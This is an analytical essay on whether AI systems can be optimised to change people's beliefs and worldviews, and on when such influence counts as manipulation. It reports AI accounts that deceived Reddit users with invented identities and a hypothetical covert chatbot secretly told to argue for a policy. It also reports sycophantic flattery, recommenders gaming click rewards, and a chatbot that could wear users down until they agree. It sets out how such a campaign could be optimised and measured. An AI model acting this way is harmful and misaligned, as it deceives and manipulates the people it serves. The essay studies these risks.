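The failed operations in OpenAI's reports are only the ones OpenAI caught on its own service. Successful operations might go undetected, since skilled operators would try to hide what they were doing.

An experiment on Reddit gives this reply some support. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions for others to challenge and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. The accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch reports that they changed minds more often than about 98% of users. When OpenAI tested the same model, GPT-4o, however, paid raters had placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers.

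This outcome is closer to a changed belief than a click or a reply is. But people go to that forum to hear counterarguments, so the AI accounts already had the attention that campaigns fail to get. Ordinary users were also not a randomised control group, and they may have picked different posts to answer. The experiment shows that AI accounts can go undetected and persuade people who have asked for an argument, but it is much weaker evidence about people who haven't asked for one.

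Slow influence is harder to rule out. When Gauthier and colleagues switched people to X's ranked feed, political attitudes shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. They could detect this only because they had assigned the feeds at random. National polls would not have revealed the shift, since users choose their feeds at different times and for their own reasons. The stealth chatbot trial is evidence against such influence, because it was designed to detect hidden influence and found very little.

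Unless the reply specifies how large the effect is, it could protect any claim about secret persuasion from any evidence. An effect of several percentage points in a single election would be hard to hide from everyone. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, spread over years and mixed with other changes, would be easy to miss, and so far only experiments have detected effects that small.

The bottleneck that Tadepalli and Simon describe affects a campaign that texts strangers, or a foreign agency with no followers, but it hardly affects X, xAI or a Chinese video app, because they already have users. Tadepalli excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

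## Aiming the advertising method at a worldview

Suppose a company wants its users to adopt a particular worldview. Its engineers could keep most of an advertising system, including the ranking, the A/B tests and the retraining, and change the outcome it learns to produce. The log now records a 1 if Ana bought her bicycle lights. It would instead record a 1 if she had come to hold the worldview. This change affects every other stage of the loop.

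| Stage | Selling a product | Spreading a worldview |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A click or purchase, logged automatically | Answers to many questions, which somebody has to ask |
| Delay before feedback | Seconds to days | Months |
| Observations | Millions or billions | Thousands |
| Exposure needed | Sometimes a single ad | Unknown |
| Competing messages | Matter until the sale | Matter for as long as the belief has to last |
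| Freedom to leave | Matters little after the sale | Can end the influence before it has worked |

### What changes at each stage

A worldview consists of many beliefs, and even one takes effort to measure. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied how chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it, a language model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated the statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Of the 2,082 people recruited for the second experiment, 903 provided usable data. The researchers excluded 483 people for using a phone, which a company could allow, but they also excluded 296 who had not described a conspiracy theory and 88 who said the summary misrepresented their view.

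A company would also have to decide what counts as success, because a change in belief is more ambiguous than a purchase. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, participants' confidence in their conspiracy theory fell by an average of 7 points out of 100, but only 12% of them crossed the midpoint from belief to scepticism, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group.

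If the company asks Ana for her views straight after a conversation, it will mostly measure influence that fades, since only about a seventh of the effect of AI persuaders remained after five to ten months. But if it waits five months for each result, it learns slowly. A team that gains 0.5% from a new test every week is 30% ahead after a year, while a team that waits five months completes two rounds and gains 1%. The slower team could test many changes side by side, but it couldn't build on any of them until the results arrived. Kokotajlo predicted in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that persuasion tools would get faster feedback than the propagandists of the past, which is true for clicks and replies but not for lasting beliefs.

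When measurement is slow and expensive, there is less data to learn from. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 56,000 conversations for training their reward model, while AdLlama's reward model was trained on 7 million pairs of ads.

An ad can produce a sale in one showing because the viewer may already want the product. Nobody knows how much exposure it takes to change a worldview, but repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Most people's conviction changed little. The chatbots were designed to encourage reflection, so a system trained to persuade might have had more effect.

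A rival's argument can change Ana's mind at any time, whereas a rival's ad can't undo a sale she has already made. The political scientist Druckman includes competition and time among the settings that shape persuasion. Kokotajlo expected large ideologies to have more powerful tools, because they would have more money and data to build them with. He thought that if every ideology had equally powerful tools, the balance between ideologies might not change.

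A slow campaign also has to keep its audience. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people, and 814 completed all four conversations. Those who stay are unlikely to be typical, and people who dislike the message have the most reason to leave.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the company randomly divides users into two equal groups and gives one of them a new version of its feed. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a two-sided 5% test, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is

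n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a click-through rate that rises from p₁ to p₂, the equivalent formula is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| What the test has to detect | Effect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 SD | 121 people |
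| Seven weeks of X's ranked feed | 0.12 SD | 1,100 people |
| A seventh of the overt effect, months later | 0.051 SD | 5,900 people |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SD | 13,600 people |
| AdLlama's 6.7% rise in clicks, from an assumed 3% | 0.012 SD | 117,000 impressions |

The click test needs the most observations but is by far the easiest to run. Meta's systems handle billions of interactions with ads a day and record every click automatically, so they can collect the required 234,000 observations in less than a minute. The stealth test needs 27,200 people to answer questions about their beliefs. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 66% of participants answered a follow-up survey five weeks later. At that rate, the company would have to recruit about 41,000 people.

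These calculations ignore clustering by treating every person and every impression as independent. A real test would need more data, because one person may see the same ad several times and Meta's trial randomised whole advertisers. Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, that number falls by 64%, from 13,600 to about 4,900 in each group.

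However, the table compares different tasks. The belief tests check whether a method works at all, while the click test checks whether one working method beats another by 6.7%. An optimising system has to make the second kind of comparison repeatedly. Detecting a 6.7% improvement in the overt conversation, a difference of 0.024 SD, would take about 27,000 people in each group. For the stealth chatbot, it would take about 3 million.

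### Substitutes for the missing signal

Records of real behaviour are hard to replace, even with a more capable model. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used thousands of randomised headline tests from the website Upworthy. A small language model with 8 billion parameters, asked which of two headlines readers would click on, was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. It favoured headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing reduced clicks. After training on records of clicks, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model without this training, was right 72.1% of the time.

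The trained model's much higher accuracy isn't comparable with the 57% of AdLlama's reward model, because Jung and An tested theirs on headline pairs with clearly different click rates. The more relevant comparison is between the trained small model and the untrained large one. If beliefs work the same way as clicks, a more capable model would only partly make up for not having a record of which messages changed people's minds.

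A company could instead infer people's beliefs from what they write. With years of Ana's messages, it could have a language model estimate her politics, as Kokotajlo suggested. Carrillo and colleagues tested how well software could predict changes of opinion from people's traits and features of their conversations. Its predictions accounted for 34% of the variation in how much people said their opinion had changed, with a typical error of about 25 points on a 100-point scale. The best predictors were people's traits, especially their trust in language models. This would help a company choose whom to target, but not what to tell them. The study also had no control group, and people's reports of having changed may be wrong. A more basic limit of inferring beliefs from text is that most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot.

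Another possibility is to use simulated respondents, which are language models that answer as members of the public would. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with real surveys. In the paper, a model is "worth" 20 respondents if its predictions are as accurate on average as a random sample of 20 people. The best model was worth 23 respondents on older surveys and 49 on polls conducted after its training. On an evenly split question, a sample of 49 people is typically off by about 7 percentage points, so it couldn't detect a shift of 1 point.

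Asking more models hardly helps, because they make the same mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 respondents on the older surveys. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. For questions that a pollster had repeated within five weeks, the earlier poll of real people was worth 286 respondents, compared with 18 to 86 for the models. A company that wants to track how opinion is moving would do better to ask some real people regularly.

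Bang and colleagues tested predictions of what people think. Models may be better at predicting how a message changes what people think, since the same error in both groups of a simulated experiment cancels out. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in Nature in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. It was often good at ranking treatments but overestimated their effects about twofold. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size.

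A company choosing between messages needs to rank them, so this is the most practical of the shortcuts. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated person for testing whole conversations. The simulation is built on a Bayesian network, which here is a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. But the experiments that GPT-4 predicted were mostly short surveys, so they don't show that a simulator can identify a message that still works after six months.

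The persuasion reward model built by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to the real target, although it added little to commercial models. They trained it only on opinion changes measured at the end of a conversation about one policy. Suppose one reply moves Ana 9 points, of which a seventh lasts, and another moves her 5 points, of which half lasts. The reward model scores the first reply higher, although its lasting effect is about 1.3 points and the second's is 2.5.

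Asking people which messages seem persuasive is cheaper than measuring attitude change, but less reliable. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, because earlier research found that these ratings rarely correlate with how much a message changes attitudes.

Simple arithmetic shows how much an imperfect proxy costs. Suppose a chatbot drafts 12 replies and sends the one with the highest proxy score. If the scores and the lasting effects both follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a random draft is

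gain = 1.63 × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' lasting effects, ρ is the correlation between those effects and the proxy, and 1.63 is how far the best of 12 random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. If σ is 2 points, a perfect proxy gains 3.3 points and one with a correlation of 0.3 gains 1 point.

The formula relies on the correlation holding even for the highest-scoring drafts, but heavy optimisation tends to produce drafts for which it doesn't. AdLlama's score kept rising after its ads had become repetitive or irrelevant. A chatbot rewarded for signs of agreement might learn to wear Ana down until she types "fair enough". A feed rewarded for the share of its users who hold a belief could raise that share by driving away users who don't hold it. Either would improve the company's figures without changing anyone's mind.

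### Whether one attitude brings others with it

A campaign would need less data if changing one attitude changed a whole worldview. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways opinions can be connected (Coppock and Green 2022, *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*). Under static constraint, knowing one of a person's opinions helps predict the others. Under dynamic constraint, a change in one opinion leads to changes in others.

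Converse found little static constraint among ordinary Americans, whose opinions on different subjects were only weakly correlated. He thought people mostly pick up new opinions from those around them and don't work out what their existing views imply. Coppock and Green cite a more recent estimate that 20 to 40% of Americans hold opinions that fit together in the static sense. But a campaign meant to spread a worldview through one issue needs dynamic constraint.

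Coppock and Green tested for it with newspaper opinion pieces. Participants read either nothing or one of four articles, which criticised Amtrak subsidies, income tax, veterans' health care or financial regulation. All four objected to government waste or interference, so a reader who accepted the general idea should have become more sceptical of government on the other subjects too. The table shows the average change in the direction each article argued for.

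| Participants | On the article's subject | On the other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.42 SD | 0.004 SD |
| Political, media and finance professionals | 0.22 SD | 0.01 SD |
| Online survey panel | 0.25 SD | −0.02 SD |

The articles changed people's views on the subjects they covered, and some of that change remained a month later, but they had almost no effect on views about the other subjects. A later *Errata* note corrects the combined spillover estimate to −1.7% of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. Even at the top of that range, an overt conversation that shifted one attitude by 0.36 SD would shift others by only about 0.02 SD. Detecting a shift that small would take about 34,000 people in each group.

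The subjects may have been too far apart, since readers learn little about banks from an article on veterans' hospitals. But two further experiments by Coppock and Green used closely related questions and also found no clear spillover. In one, a graph led about 25 percentage points more people to believe that income inequality had grown, but hardly changed whether they thought the economic system was fair. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports a similar experiment, which gave 2,414 Americans facts about inequality and social mobility and told some of them explicitly that the two were connected. Beliefs about the targeted subject changed substantially, but related beliefs did not.

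Other experiments have found spillover. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) first surveyed about 6,000 people in two studies to map which attitudes went together. They then changed attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking, and found that other attitudes moved too, typically more if they were close to the target on the map. Coppock and Green cite a field experiment in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking people out of one conspiracy theory also weakened their belief in unrelated ones.

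The findings are compatible if changing one attitude affects only those closely linked to it. Conspiracy theories would then be an unusually favourable case, because they are so closely linked to one another. The links may also differ from person to person. In Grossmann's interview *How we connect our political beliefs*, Mark Brandt argues that beliefs which go together across society need not be connected in an individual's mind. A campaign might therefore need to map each person's beliefs separately.

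A chatbot could help to draw one. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) notes that fact-checks reliably correct beliefs but barely change attitudes, and suggests that the attitudes often don't depend on those beliefs. The study used language models to identify the beliefs each person considered central to an attitude. *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) also provides some evidence, from three experiments, that well-connected attitudes are no harder to change than others. A campaign that targeted such attitudes might get more spillover than the newspaper articles did, but its designers would still have to show that the change reached beyond the neighbours.

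The professionals in Coppock and Green's experiment had more consistent opinions than other people, yet changing one opinion didn't change the rest. Coppock and Green suggest that people in politics become consistent because others criticise them for being inconsistent. In a further experiment, prompting people to be more consistent made those who favoured smaller government support slightly less spending. If that explanation is right, people's worldviews depend heavily on whom they associate with. A feed that changes whom Ana follows, as X's ranked feed did for some users, might then affect her worldview more than a chatbot that argues about one policy at a time, but nobody has tested this directly.

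### What it costs to persuade one person

Advertising can pay for itself because each extra sale helps fund more ads, but changing a belief usually brings in no money, so somebody has to decide what the change is worth. Simon cited an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate is from a journal article that Hedrih summarised in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026). The article's 2025 draft, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, shows where the figures come from.

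In the researchers' survey experiment, a video and a chatbot each raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first, but the gain had shrunk to about 5 points a month later. The researchers then tried three ways of finding people to talk with a chatbot.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ads, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 |
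| The same ads, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, which assumes that the chatbot works as well on these people as it did in the survey experiment. For video ads, the researchers assumed that only 1% of the survey effect would survive outside the experiment, because viewers pay less attention. At $50 per 1,000 viewings, the cost per person persuaded is

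$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, video ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than chatbots, and they are cheaper if they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect. Someone typing replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an ad to finish, so it is reasonable to discount the effect of video ads somewhat more. But the researchers acknowledge that people recruited through ads engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants did, so the cost estimate doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

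Newer chatbots compare better with video ads. In the later comparison by Chen and colleagues, models from 2025 were about one and a half times as persuasive as a video on college fees for immigrants. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall to between about $32 and $49. Video ads would still be cheaper if they kept more than about 3% of their survey effect. The cost also depends on which side the chatbots take, since they were considerably more persuasive when they argued for a policy than against it.

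These prices apply only while willing people are available. The paid survey website had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid version of the Facebook and Instagram ad, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. That is 0.9%, the same as the reply rate to the campaign texts in Wisconsin. The researchers estimate that if 130 million American adults saw the ad, it would lead to 1.1 million conversations and change 57,000 minds. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000. The two methods persuade almost the same share of the people who see an ad, but YouTube already sells audiences of that size, while nobody has tried to recruit a million people for political conversations.

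In all these estimates, a "persuaded" person is one more supporter of a single policy a month later. Suppose a worldview involved only three such policies, each needing its own paid conversation at $2.39, and each conversation won over 5% of people. If the same 5% changed their minds every time, a person persuaded on all three would cost about $143. If the three changes were independent, only one person in 8,000 would change their mind on all three, at a cost of about $57,000. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, because some people are easier to persuade than others. Existing experiments can't narrow the range because they didn't try to change the same person's mind on several policies in turn.

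## When influence is manipulation and what it does to autonomy

A chatbot that persuades people at a cost of $48 each may simply be giving them good arguments, so the cost doesn't show whether it wrongs them. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and leaves the decision to her, and from coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly contrasts manipulation with honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Manipulation lies somewhere between persuasion and coercion, but philosophers disagree about where, and their disagreements affect how to judge feeds, ads and chatbots.

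Three cases show the differences. In the first, Ana's feed shows her more bicycle videos because she watches them, and after a few months she cares about cycling much more than she otherwise would have, though nobody planned this. In the second, a shop pays to show her a bicycle-light ad labelled "Sponsored". In the third, the owner of her chatbot favours a basic income and has secretly told the chatbot to mention accurate arguments for one whenever they fit the conversation, much as in the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues.

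### Influence that people cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Secrecy matters because a person who knows that somebody is trying to influence her can discount the message, look for another source or give in knowingly. If she doesn't know, somebody else shapes a decision that she believes is her own.

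The covert chatbot fits this account well and resembles a thought experiment from the same philosophers. In it, your friends know you ought to drink less, so they post true articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, without telling you why. The philosophers still count the friends' posts as manipulation, even though you end up doing what you already thought you should do, for accurate reasons.

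The labelled ad mostly doesn't count as manipulation, because Ana knows that a shop paid for it and what the shop wants. But she doesn't know why the system picked her or this moment. If it has learned that she spends more after a bad day and times the ad to follow one, she can't learn that from the word "Sponsored", and the ad is manipulative despite its label. Ana is just as unaware of her feed's influence, but these philosophers call hidden influence manipulation only if somebody intended it to be hidden. Nobody had any intentions about Ana and bicycles, so on their account the feed doesn't manipulate her.

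*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; March 2026 version) gives counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Most people call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, although the target usually knows what is going on. Defenders of this view can reply that such a person was not manipulated, because she either faced pressure she could not resist, which is coercion, or knowingly accepted a bad reason.

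It is also unclear what must be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is there. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a definition that requires the system's objective to be hidden from the user. A feed could meet this condition if its owner said it showed people what they liked but had trained it to maximise viewing time. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

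### Influence that damages reasoning

Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on a person's thinking. In the most literal version, manipulation bypasses thought altogether, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Almost nothing that people call manipulation does that. A looser version covers any influence that works through something other than reasons, but this is too broad, because it includes a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet or a smart jacket at a job interview.

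The encyclopedia describes a more precise proposal by the philosopher Robert Noggle. In 1996 Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong, each in its own way. For example, a manipulator might try to give someone a false belief or a fear that is out of proportion. Noggle's 2025 account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. It also covers nagging and peer pressure, because acting against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake.

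By this standard the label on the ad matters much less. An ad that gives the brightness and price of the lights doesn't manipulate Ana, but one that leads her to overestimate her risk of being hit by a car does, even if it is labelled. Whether the feed manipulated her depends on how it changed her. Coming to love cycling isn't a mistake, but a feed might also learn to start people on long series of videos, which they finish only because of the time they have already spent. Carroll and colleagues give this as an example of how a system rewarded for engagement could exploit a common error.

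The chatbot's arguments are all accurate, so any mistake would have to come from what it selects. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion and argues for it with true premises, but deliberately leaves out a fact because she thinks her listener would wrongly count it against her conclusion. Breakey argues that she has wronged him if he had no strong reason to expect this, because he never agreed to hear a selection and she has taken over a judgement he was entitled to make.

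Breakey exempts salespeople, politicians and others whose audience expects a one-sided case, which covers the labelled ad. Lack of space is also an excuse, so a chatbot with two sentences to spare in an answer about part-time jobs could fairly use them for its best argument. That excuse is weaker for a chatbot that talks to Ana for months, because it has plenty of chances to mention what a basic income would cost. If it did, it would no longer be suppressing evidence, and the remaining objection would be to its hidden purpose.

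### Systems without intentions

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use, but don't settle on one definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how its influence would serve some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one definition they discuss, the system harms a person if she ends up worse off than she would have been without its action. The table shows how these features apply to the three cases.

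| | Feed that shifts tastes | Labelled ad | Covert chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Present if later clicks count towards the reward | Present, because the system is rewarded for sales | None needed in training, since the owner gave it an instruction |
| Intent | Only if the system reliably acts on the incentive | The advertiser's | The owner's |
| Covertness | High | Low about the aim, higher about the targeting | High |
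| Harm | Depends on what Ana would otherwise have come to like | Depends on whether she needs the lights | Depends partly on whether a basic income is a good idea |

An incentive alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. If the definition leaves out intent, a system that happened on a harmful tactic once while exploring, and never repeated it, would count as manipulative. Harm is the hardest feature of manipulation to agree on. If harm is measured against a user's tastes before they opened an app, any change could count as harm, including one that came from learning something. If it is measured against the tastes they would have developed without the app's feed, someone has to decide whether the alternative is a chronological feed, a rival's app or no app at all.

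Intent, in this sense, doesn't require a human-like mind. One possible test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained showed left-wing users right-wing articles because this increased later clicks. Training wouldn't have favored showing those articles if they hadn't had that effect. A model that only predicts the next click would probably fail the test. But the company and the model together might pass it if the company repeatedly retrains the model and keeps whichever version holds users longest.

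The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries variations of a platform and keeps those that increase some behaviour. The algorithm might settle on methods that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that no manipulation has occurred because nobody intended it, and others would say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead argues that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether a method works by showing people good reasons.

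Klenk's account fits the way companies optimise feeds and chatbots, because an A/B test shows whether a change worked but usually not why. OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter people when it approved an update without measuring sycophancy. On Klenk's view, a company can manipulate people by failing to check how its product wins their approval. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers remain responsible for system behaviour they did not foresee.

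### Autonomy and adaptive preferences

Manipulation doesn't always harm its target, so many philosophers explain what is wrong with it by appealing to autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. In an influential account associated with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, people are autonomous when they endorse their own desires on reflection. On this account, a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't is not fully governing herself, whereas Ana is if she thinks about her new love of cycling and is glad of it. The account allows for outside influence, which is an advantage, since nobody's desires are free of it.

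As a practical check, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. A company could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

The second question runs into a problem that Jon Elster examined in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive because it has adjusted to what is available without the fox noticing. He distinguishes it from a deliberate effort to be content with what one can have. The fox would sincerely say that he doesn't want the grapes. Similarly, someone whose feed has stopped showing long articles may come to find them tedious and approve of the feed for leaving them out. The more completely an influence succeeds, the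 more fully its target will endorse the result, so we can't use that endorsement to tell good persuasion from thorough indoctrination.

John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if she would not reject the process that produced it once she understood that process. This test helps with the covert chatbot, since Ana could learn about the secret instruction and see whether she still supported a basic income. Salvi and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They told people which books the chatbot had been paid to promote, and most of those who had kept their book still kept it after learning this. But the test works less well for a changed worldview, because the person would judge the process by standards that the process may have given her.

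Sarah Buss has questioned whether manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. One reply is that a person can make her own choice and still be less able to reach her goals because somebody has misled her about how to reach them. The encyclopedia also describes a case in which manipulation supports autonomy: a friend manipulates a woman to stop her from going back to an abusive partner she has firmly decided to leave. Even here, an honest way to help her would have been better.

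### Which version of a person should count

An engineer who accepts all this still has to choose what the system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

If her past preferences count, the assistant should refuse. This seems right if she is just tempted, but wrong if her doctor has since told her that the diagnosis was a mistake. If her present preferences count, the assistant should order the food, and her attempt to bind herself was pointless. If her final preferences count, the assistant can do best by soothing her worries until she no longer cares about her diet. She would end up satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

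The researchers compare eight objectives, including these three. Several failures in the table come from the earlier examples of Bob and the conspiracy videos, the man who would hate life as a poet, and the tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise.

| Preferences that count | A case in which the objective fails |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Converting Bob pays if the horizon is long enough |
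| Those the person ends up with | Converting Bob pays even over a single step |
| Those the person started with | The assistant pushes the poet into a life he hates |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The poet again, and the system can't help people improve on their natural course |
| Those at each moment, provided that they develop as they would have without the system | In most of the examples, the system may do nothing |
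| Those at the present moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait wins |
| Those of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| Those of every possible version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | The trainer may not nudge the tired woman |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the safest. The system may influence a person only if every version of her would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. The researchers conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable. They take some comfort in the fact that people help one another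 acceptably without having solved the problem.

Part of the difficulty is that their mathematics can only indirectly represent people's wishes about being influenced. Alice's first request was such a wish, because she wanted protection from her later requests. People also ask to be changed, as when they take a class to learn to enjoy opera. An assistant that could record such wishes would have better guidance than any of the eight rules provides, but it would still need a way to determine when Alice may withdraw hers.

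### The case for influence

Parents, teachers, novels and friends all shape what people want, and few people feel wronged by this. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would rule out software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, because the software is meant to change what pupils believe. Even a chatbot that tells someone their train has been cancelled is changing what that person believes.

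Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, make a related argument. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and the wording affects what patients decide. They argue that if some influence is unavoidable, it can't be wrong to choose it deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car in which passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse the shove. Similarly, something has to go at the top of a feed, but this doesn't entitle the owner to put whatever serves his own cause there.

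The objection does show that a useful standard can't just compare being influenced with not being influenced. Good teachers influence their pupils openly, give reasons and leave them better able to disagree. Much upbringing falls short of that, because children acquire loyalties and habits before they can assess them. They can at least reconsider as adults if they meet other views.

People can also allege manipulation to dismiss choices they dislike. Sarah Skwire suggested that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called some sales practices manipulative because they could not believe that consumers would freely make the choices they did. Anyone who judges whether a feed has corrupted its users' politics faces the same temptation to dismiss views they dislike.

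### Deliberation as a standard

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, look for a standard for judging a chatbot's influence that people can accept without agreeing about politics. They use deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about which way opinions should change may still accept this process as fair. If a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as the polls do, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable.

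The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 topics, which covered 65 policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion with the change in one of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023.

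Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a chatbot. This association was statistically significant for questions about American politics and about how chatbots should behave, and it was absent among people who had talked about travel. The polls reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbot conversations did not reduce it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, though they did not test this.

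The researchers acknowledge several limits. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is perfectly neutral. The standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and people elsewhere may not share it. Polls also go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll, and it would then be wrong to penalise the chatbot for the difference.

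A more basic weakness is that the researchers describe their standard as procedural but compare only outcomes. The covert chatbot would pass if deliberating citizens also moved towards supporting a basic income, even though its owner had hidden the campaign from users. Average changes could also conceal serious manipulation of a few people, like the 2% of vulnerable users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results can come from different mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The benchmark is more useful for identifying chatbots that should be investigated because they move people the opposite way from informed discussion, especially if this benefits the company that made them.

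### Selling a product and changing a worldview

Most accounts of manipulation judge the method, so they treat a missionary who argues openly more leniently than a shop that sells bicycle lights by stealth. The aim still matters, because it affects how well people can protect themselves. If Ana regrets buying the lights, she can return them or avoid the shop, because the ad didn't change the standards she uses to judge the purchase. A change of worldview does change those standards, which makes later regret a reasonable check on advertising but a poor one on conversion. Protection against conversion therefore depends more on the conditions beforehand. Ana should know what somebody is trying to do, be able to leave, and be able to hear from people who disagree. Somebody who signs up for a church's introductory course usually has all three. A user of the covert chatbot can leave, but its purpose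 is hidden, so she doesn't know she has a reason to.

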